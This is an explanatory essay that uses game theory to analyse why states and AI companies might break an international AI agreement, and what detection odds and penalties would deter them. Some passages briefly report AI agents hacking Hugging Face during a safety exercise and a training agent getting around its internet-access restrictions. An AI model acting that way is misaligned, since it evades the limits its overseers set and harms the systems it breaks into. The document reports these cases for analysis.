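# Why countries and companies are tempted to develop AI alone, and what would make breaking an international AI agreement costly

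## What counts as defecting from an AI agreement, and when does it pay?

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept limits on how they develop AI, or common rules for developing it. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and two kinds of AI that may follow from it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. No binding agreement limiting frontier AI development seems to exist, so the evidence on how states would keep or break one comes from formal models, older treaties on other subjects, and proposals.

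Suppose two states, A and B, agree that neither will train an AI system with more than a set amount of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that training and running AI requires. Inspectors visit the big data centres on both sides. A year in, officials in A propose secretly training a system for eight months on tens of thousands of chips at an undeclared site. They expect the result to be well beyond anything B has. If B finds the site early, B restarts its own programme and stops selling parts to A, and A loses the agreement and a good deal of money. If B finds it late, A is ahead and may be able to stay there. A's leaders need not be reckless to take the proposal seriously, because they may well suspect that officials in B have proposed the same thing.

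### Kinds of agreement, and ways to fail them

A and B agreed on a cap, which limits how far anyone may take AI development. A pause is a cap set at the present level. States could instead adopt common safety rules, which govern how AI is developed but not how far. These might require tests before release or protection against theft of the finished model. States could also set up a joint development project, pool their chips and researchers, and promise not to build a rival system separately.

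The amount of hardware needed to cheat depends on the rule being broken. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) studied agreements that rely on AI chips with an extra built-in processor, which can prove to outsiders what the chip has done. They judge that evading rules on AI development would require compromising a large number of these chips. Compromising a few would allow some violations of rules on deployment or fine-tuning (further training that alters a finished model), and smuggling a powerful model out of the controlled system might require compromising only one. If they are right, a cap on large training runs is easier to monitor than most safety rules. Joint projects are also vulnerable, because a partner could leave with a copy of what everyone built.

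A state defects from any of these agreements if it secretly violates the terms, as A does with its hidden project, or openly withdraws. A state that refuses to join is a non-party and has broken no promise, although its data centres can undo a cap just as thoroughly. All three have happened under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Israel and Pakistan never signed.

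A country that refuses to join an agreement has to be handled differently from one that joins and then breaks it. Inspectors have no right to enter a country that never agreed to admit them, and nobody can fairly punish it for breaking a promise it never made. Members can only make staying out less attractive or joining more attractive. For the country to join, it must be better off inside the agreement than outside, even with the drawbacks of membership. Economists call this requirement the participation constraint.

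### Governments sign, companies build

Governments would sign an AI agreement, but companies do most of the frontier development. A government that wants to comply must therefore restrain its own firms, which may still have money at stake in their next training run. A government may also find it convenient not to monitor its firms closely.

Even a modest agreement would require governments to oversee their own AI companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American state broadcaster VOA that before the United States and China could notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, each would need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report them. A cap on AI training would demand far more, because a government would have to know what its companies train and on which chips, and be able to stop them.

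In the United States, the companies have so far made pledges. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes a White House statement, lists Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia as promising an outside auditor by the end of December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These pledges cover oversight and do not include any caps.

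Companies can also move their work abroad. In November 2026 the US government announced new restrictions to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Those restrictions were meant to keep a rival behind, but a firm under a cap at home could likewise rent chips in a country that never joined the agreement. President Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A government that meant to uphold a cap would probably want some power to impose such penalties, whatever their merits as economic policy.

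### Two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard explanations for why two states that both prefer a cap to a race might end up racing. Suppose each state scores 3 if both keep the cap, 1 if both break it, and 0 if it keeps the cap while the other breaks it. Which explanation applies can then depend on the score a state gets for breaking the cap alone.

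| What the states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both break it | 1 each | 1 each |
| One breaks it alone | Breaker 4, keeper 0 | Breaker 2, keeper 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by breaking the cap whether B keeps it (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or breaks it (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both break the cap and get 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to keep the cap does not help by itself, because each side still does best by breaking it.

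In the coordination game, often called a stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat on a partner who complies, perhaps because A's leaders fear losing control of a system built in a hurry. Yet a state that expects cheating should still cheat, so two states can race out of mistrust alone. With these numbers, A should keep the cap if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to keep it. If p is that likelihood, keeping the cap brings A an average of 3p and breaking it brings 2p + (1 − p), which are equal when p is one half. Inspections and hotlines can do much to prevent a race in this game because the parties lack reassurance.

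Politicians' remarks don't reveal their true scores, but they are the only evidence available. In September 2026 Trump said that the United States led China in AI by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China has a reason to keep racing because it is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both attitudes fit the prisoner's dilemma. Some remarks hint at the other game. By November Trump was worrying aloud that the technology "may be too super", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control alongside a vastly superior superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* recounts. If heads of government came to share Wang's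 view, they would give breaking a cap alone a lower score. For now it would be imprudent to design an agreement that assumes they do.

No world authority can compel a state to keep a treaty, so an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to join and keep it. Mutual confidence may be enough to achieve this in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the parties have to change the payoffs, most obviously by penalizing cheating.

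### When defection pays

How large must that cost be? Let G be what successful defection would add for A, compared with complying while B complies. Let L be what A would lose, against the same baseline, if B caught it in time. Let q be the chance that B does catch it in time. The words "in time" matter, because a discovery that comes when A's lead is already beyond recovery is a success for A. Defection then carries an expected gain of (1 − q) × G and an expected loss of q × L. Compliance pays when

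q × L ≥ (1 − q) × G, or, rearranged, q ≥ G / (G + L).

Suppose the hidden project would be worth 60 to A, but A would lose 20 if B discovered it early. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters. A expects to gain from the project if the chance of early discovery is below 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. If A puts that chance at 60%, it expects to gain 0.4 × 60 = 24 and to lose 0.6 × 20 = 12, so it goes ahead even though B would probably catch it.

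There are three levers: lower G, raise L, or raise q.

| Gain from success (G) | Loss if caught in time (L) | Chance of timely detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 60 | 60 | 50% |
| 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 600 | 20 | 97% |

The last row shows the case that worries people about AGI. If leaders think that getting there first would bring lasting wealth or military superiority, G becomes so large that a penalty of ordinary size deters defection only if detection is nearly certain. Formal models of AI races also include the risk that a hastily built system harms its own builder, which lowers G.

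Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test a random one in every thousand finished chip devices. If a cheater slips in 1,000 tampered devices, the chance that at least one is tested is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, which is below the 75% in the example. Testing two in a thousand would raise it to about 86%. But a cheater who needs only 100 devices would have less than a 10% chance of being caught this way at the lower sampling rate. A cheater could also make chips in secret, stockpile legal ones that lack the extra processor, or divert devices to an undeclared site. A sensible cheater would choose the method with the lowest q, so strong factory inspections achieve little if nobody watches the warehouses. Aarne and Petrie therefore plan for several layers of detection, including searches by intelligence agencies. They assume that some form of retaliation will deter any violation inspectors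 can detect, which is true only if L is large enough for the q that inspectors achieve.

The same formula applies to open withdrawal. B sees a withdrawal at once, so q becomes the chance that B responds soon enough to matter. A can lower q by preparing in secret and announcing its exit late.

False alarms make deterrence harder. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Nobody suggests that the US government ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if such agents reached sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Suppose B wrongly punishes a compliant A with probability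 f. A then loses an average of f × L even when it complies, and the threshold rises to (G + f × L) / (G + L). At f = 10%, with G at 60 and L at 20, it rises only from 75% to 77.5%, but with L at 180 it rises from 25% to 32.5%. Harsher penalties still deter more, but they also make mistakes more harmful, and a state that fears unjust punishment has a reason not to sign.

### What the United States and China have agreed so far

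Officials from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping established a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the White House's term for AI as a whole, not superintelligence in the stricter sense.) Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology policy director, said at the time that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

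Neither measure limits development, so a state can train the largest system it can afford without defecting. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the scope of the incident channel was still unclear. The next day Trump announced that the two would do "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or date. The next formal round of the dialogue was due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. It remains unconfirmed whether officials met that day or produced anything. Before Shenzhen, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had said that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future, and little in the weeks since suggests he was wrong.

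The Shenzhen talks produced something closer to a rule. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. So q depends on ordinary spying, and L on whatever response governments improvise. With both near zero, the promise holds only if G is near zero or below, meaning each army would keep humans in charge anyway. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave some reason to doubt this when he told VOA that China's military has sought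 to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries.

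## What does a country or a company gain by developing AI alone?

G, the gain from successful defection, counts only benefits that a state would not have had inside the agreement. Hospitals using today's AI systems to read scans, for example, could continue to do so under a cap that forbids bigger systems. G therefore depends on how much of each supposed benefit of frontier AI goes only to whoever is ahead, and for how long. Companies face the same calculation when they decide whether to keep training while a rival might stop.

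### Income

Customers already pay a great deal for frontier AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company disclosed this in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus American companies file before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives third-quarter figures from an amended version of the filing.

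OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not gone public, and its figures come from unnamed people who knew what it told investors in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the operating loss. The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, so the columns below are only roughly comparable.

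| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Basis | Company filing; interim figures, normally unaudited | Unnamed sources |

Annualised revenue, which extends a recent sales pace to a full year, is less reliable. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's figure came down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting treatment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

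The companies are spending on the assumption that their income will grow substantially. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Financial Express puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion at the end of September, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives a lower figure of at least $417 billion since late 2025, which excludes contracts that are cancellable or still planned. Either sum reflects what Anthropic's managers expect to earn, and they could be wrong. But the company must make the binding payments regardless, so it has a strong reason to keep producing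 models that sell.

Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued could therefore lose most of its sales quite quickly. If every company stopped together, though, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and old models would presumably keep selling. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much revenue companies would lose under a cap that they all followed.

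A lead in sales also fades quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by only about four months. The Chinese firm Moonshot offers an open-weight model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and the general price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers do pay extra for the best model, at least while it remains the best.

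Income is a weak motive for a state that cheats in secret, because the state can't openly sell a system it has promised not to build. It could sell products developed with the system's help, but releasing many of them suddenly might reveal the programme. Income matters more to a state that is considering withdrawing openly, or one that never joined the agreement.

### Productivity

For a country, the larger economic prize would be higher productivity across all industries. Businesses seem to expect some of it. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). But this spending doesn't show how much the companies gain, which is hard to measure even inside an AI company. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than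 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, but R&D World reports that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". R&D World also reports that Uber struggled to connect more AI-written code with more value for its users.

Expectations for AGI are far higher. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within about five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that result alongside the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. If the sceptics are right, most of the productivity gain would arrive visibly and over years, so other states would have time to respond.

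A country can also use frontier AI without building it. The short online essay *Towards mutually assured cooperation* claims that the economic gains are similar whether countries develop AI together or alone, though it offers no evidence. But a country that relies on someone else's AI can be cut off by the supplier. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that in June a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public release. (They say that Claude largely wrote this part of their article and that they edited it.) They argue that a great power needs its own cutting-edge AI. On productivity alone, I would count independence as insurance, which may be worth paying for but is worth much less than AI's whole value to the economy.

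### Military and cyber power

A lead in AI counts for more in military competition than in commerce, because armies care about being stronger than a particular opponent. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a speculative extreme case in which superintelligence, which nobody has, gives its owner a "wonder weapon" that overrides an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems.

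The best current evidence concerns cyber operations. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Independent reviewers had checked roughly 198 of them by hand. A state that had such a model to itself could break into many foreign networks. The advantage would shrink as rivals built similar models or software makers repaired the flaws, which is why Anthropic gave defenders access first.

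Dodge and Hochberg also describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to do 80% to 90% of the work of attacking about thirty targets, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg cite the campaign as a reason to distrust China. It also suggests that a state can get some of the offensive value of frontier AI by using a rival's product, even if it doesn't lead in AI itself.

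In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another. He argues that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome such a deterrent, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

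A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Suppose it had 2,000 essential steps, each 99.9% reliable, and failures were independent. The chance that every step worked would be 0.999^2000, or about 14%. Backup systems would improve those odds, but the attacker would still have to estimate them from simulations, and the defender could add decoys. A cyberattack on command systems might disable the weapons only for a while. Fearon points out that a desperate state could get around missile defence by smuggling bombs into the other country and hiding them there in advance.

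Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, and that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race does not rule the world, and if AGI undermines it, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins. Fearon's case seems strong on conquest of a nuclear-armed state, his main concern, but it puts less of a limit on what a front-runner could gain from spying, sabotage or pressure on countries without nuclear weapons. Leaders also act on their own estimate of G, which may well be higher than his.

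### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead in AI could grow by itself if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, because the company with the best system would then also do research fastest. Even a short head start might then be worth a lot.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure deserves some caution. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

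The two findings are easy to reconcile. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation treats the share of work as a share of working time and ignores any extra experiments that researchers can now run, so the true speedup could be larger. It could also be smaller, because Claude takes time to do its work and people have to check it. The rise in Claude's share over six months is much more striking than its current level, and if the rise continued for another year, the calculated speedup would be much larger.

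Anthropic appears to be counting on AI that improves AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz describes this process, "closing the loop", as its core business plan. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

A company can benefit from a model without selling it. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger system it called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article argued that if Anthropic kept developing AI internally while others slowed down, it would most likely reach AGI first. That is one person's guess, but it explains why an agreement that covered only public releases would leave much of the temptation to develop AI alone.

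### Could a lead become permanent?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the most detailed argument that the leading country could come to dominate through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He says he holds his conclusions lightly.

At present, a larger economy does not normally pull away from a smaller one just because it is larger. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between them stays the same for ever. Davidson thinks AGI would change this once machines could do physical as well as mental work. A country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more machines. Growth would then speed up over time. In his simplest model, output at time t is

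Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment works out as k × Y, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Take two economies that start at 60 and 40, with k at 0.001 and time in years. They begin by growing at 6% and 4%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
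| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it can describe growth only for a period before physical limits set in. It also leaves out trade. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if it acted alone, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world alone.

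Davidson considers that plausible for the United States if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The multiplier has to apply to the ratio between the country's output and the rest of the world's, since eight times the US share of 25% would be 200%. A ratio of 1 to 3 becomes 8 to 3, which is a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

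No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson answers that if everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would keep its share of the world total, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss. This argument holds only if everyone loses about the same proportion. A leader that relied on imported chip-making machines might lose more than the others, and its share could drop below half.

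The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can steal it, buy it and take it apart, or learn from what the leader publishes. Davidson thinks that when OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, a single graph of its performance made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. To prevent such copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling profitably abroad. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there.

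A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks it overrates rivals' ability to copy the leader's research. Once AI systems do all the secret research, the commenter argues, no human employee can leak it and no human spy can get a job in the laboratory. Even so, this scenario requires that the leader have a head start of months or years, and that the rest of the world neither attack it nor impose a very strong trade embargo.

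Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might worry that a majority of them could later do the same to the rest, though a shared ideology might hold the bloc together. The leader could then make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes.

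Davidson thinks it less likely that one company could do this. A company with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. But he estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since added that faster doubling looks more plausible if AI software first improves itself very rapidly.

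The argument depends on AGI that automates physical work, growth that keeps accelerating, a majority of world output and successful secrecy. It also leaves out the chance that other countries would use force to prevent this outcome. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. A sensible government would think it unlikely that all these conditions hold, but even a low probability may affect its decision. In the earlier example, a successful secret project was worth 60 to A and early discovery meant a loss of 20. Suppose A's leaders see a one-in-ten chance that the lead becomes permanent, and value that outcome at 600. G then rises to 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600, or 114, and the chance of timely detection needed to deter them rises from 75% to 85%.

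### What restraint costs one company

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the new policy has non-binding safety goals, regular risk reports and some outside review, and it recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026) adds that Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model while it believed it had a significant lead.

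In a June 2026 post about a coordinated pause among frontier laboratories, the company warned that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. It also argued that a pause by only one laboratory would achieve much less, according to a summary by a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. These statements serve a company that would rather not stop, but a company willing to stop if others did would probably say the same. Kaplan's reasoning fits both games described earlier, because the worst result in each is to keep the cap while the other side breaks it.

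A one-month delay could cost Anthropic roughly $2 billion in revenue in a quarter. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, or nearly 14% a month. If the delay set that growth back by a month, the company would bring in about $15 billion in a quarter instead of $17 billion. The real loss could be smaller, because existing models would keep selling in the meantime, or larger if customers left for a rival and stayed there. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for compute. The SpaceXAI contracts alone come to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, although the company could use idle training chips to serve customers.

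Companies still paused training in 2026. Anthropic delayed a new frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the finished model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). OpenAI says the August pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September it announced another pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

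These decisions are good evidence that a frontier company can stop a training programme at short notice and survive, but weaker evidence that it would accept a cap. Each company was responding to a danger to itself, and Anthropic's delay protected the asset that gives it a lead. Each also decided for itself when to start again, and no outsider had to confirm that the training had stopped. Under a cap, other governments would have a say in when the wait ended, and it could last for years, giving a cheating rival far more time to catch up.

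It is also unclear from the accounts what the pauses cost. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the quarter that included its August pause, then stayed level in October and November. But OpenAI was also cutting prices and launching new models during those months, and a delay in training would normally affect sales only later, when the next model was late.

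## When do the gains from racing outweigh the shared risk?

A country that hurries to build AGI keeps most of the benefit of getting there first, but it shares the danger with everyone else. Its leaders must weigh a better chance of winning against a higher chance of a disaster that would hit their own country too. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research institute, reduce that comparison to four numbers and apply their model to the United States and China.

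### Four numbers

Two countries choose at the same time between restraint, which means developing AGI at an ordinary pace, and racing, which means speeding up by neglecting safety. Exactly one country will build AGI first. It gets A, and the other gets B, the value of using AGI that someone else built. (A and B are now payoffs, not the two states of the earlier examples.) If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one races, the restrained country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AGI or someone using it to make weapons.

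In this model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do, so restraint means building it carefully rather than not building it. The model therefore fits an agreement on common safety rules better than a cap on AI development.

Suppose A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 5. If both countries are restrained, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. A country that races alone comes first 70% of the time, so it can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − 5 = 77. Its restrained rival can expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 − 5 = 53. If both race, each can expect 65.

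Racing against a restrained rival therefore brings in 12 and costs 5. The 12 comes from raising the chance of being first from 0.5 to 0.7, with A − B, or 60, at stake. In general, racing pays against a restrained rival when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the left side is larger and in a coordination game if c is larger. A small change in x can decide which game they are in. At x = 0.45, for instance, haste gives so little advantage that a country gains only 3 by racing, which is less than c = 5.

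A country whose rival is already racing does better by racing too, however large c is. It loses c, here 5, whether or not it races, and racing raises its chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.5, which is again worth 12. If c is 15, mutual restraint is stable, because a country that broke it would get 67 instead of 70. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stopped alone would get 43 instead of 55.

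When the danger, c, is 15, a country's best choice depends on the probability, r, that it assigns to its rival showing restraint. Racing gains the country 12 whatever the rival does and loses it 15r on average, so restraint is the better choice only if r is above 80%. If c rose to 24, that threshold would fall to 50%.

Racing is always the better response to a racer only because Abraham and colleagues apply the full c as soon as anyone races, even if the careful country reaches AGI first. If only AGI built by a racer were dangerous, the careful country could prevent the disaster by reaching AGI first, and with these numbers it should stay restrained even against a racer once c exceeds 40. The result would also change if a second racer added to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a possible extension of their model.

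### Adding a penalty

This step adds a penalty for racing, which the RAND model does not include. Suppose any country that races can expect to lose a further 8, perhaps through lost trade. That could mean a certain loss of 8 or a 50% chance of losing 16. The table shows the expected payoff from each choice, with c at its original value of 5.

| | Restraint | Racing, no penalty | Racing, penalty of 8 | Racing, penalty of 13 |
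|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is restrained | 70 | 77 | 69 | 64 |
| Rival races | 53 | 65 | 57 | 52 |

With a penalty of 8, restraint is better if the rival is restrained (70 against 69), but racing is still better if the rival races (57 against 53). The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but a fragile one, because a country should choose restraint only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. Once the expected penalty exceeds 12, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

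A penalty above 7 is enough to protect an agreement that both sides are keeping, because the shared danger of 5 makes up the rest of the 12. If the rival is already racing, the danger no longer counts toward the 12, so the penalty has to cover all of it. The penalty must also apply to a country that started racing only because the other one did. With just two countries, the one meant to impose it would be racing too, so the penalty would probably have to come from other states or an automatic mechanism.

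Both thresholds rise quickly with the value of coming first. If A were 600, the value given earlier to a permanent lead, racing would gain 0.2 × 560 = 112, and a penalty of 13 would make almost no difference.

### When the choice repeats

Governments often revise their AI policies, so a repeated game describes the race better than a single choice does. When the same players face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating in the next round if the other cheats in this one. The threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both players cheat. Because they will cheat in the last round whatever happens, the threat can't deter cheating in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows when the game will end, players who care enough about the future can keep cooperating.

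Abraham and colleagues model a game between two countries in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. They consider a rule called grim trigger, under which both countries show restraint until one of them races, and then both race until the end. AGI weakens this threat of retaliation because its arrival ends the game, so a country that first races in that round never faces retaliation.

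This calculation leaves out, for now, anything the countries earn before AGI. A country that cheats gains 12 if AGI arrives in that round. Cheating also sets off racing that lasts until AGI arrives, so the shared cost of 5 becomes certain. A country therefore gains more than it loses by cheating only if the chance of AGI in each round is above 5/12, or about 42%. At a 10% chance, the average gain is 1.2, which is too small to justify cheating, while at 50% it is 6, which is enough.

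An agreement could therefore hold while AGI seems distant and collapse as leaders start to think it is close, even if nothing else changes. A round in this model is best understood as the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each month and the rival needed six months, the chance that AGI would arrive before any response would be 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%, and restraint would fail. If the rival needed only one month, the chance would be 10%, and restraint would hold comfortably.

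Countries also earn something from AI before AGI arrives, which Abraham and colleagues call interim returns. Suppose that in each round without AGI, a country earns 2 if both are restrained, 1 if both race, and 3 if it races alone. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the wait lasts nine rounds on average, and permanent restraint is worth 88 while cheating is worth 77. If mutual racing instead earns 2 a round and mutual restraint earns 1, restraint falls to 79 and cheating rises to 85, so the agreement fails even though AGI is still far off.

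It is hard to tell which set of figures is more accurate. Racing is expensive, as OpenAI's losses suggest, but it also produces better models, and businesses and patients would miss some of their benefits if everyone slowed down. Abraham and colleagues offer no estimates. They also assume that the chance of AGI is the same whether or not anyone races. This seems to overstate the case for restraint, because a race would presumably bring AGI sooner and leave less time to punish whoever started it.

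### More racers, and what they know about each other

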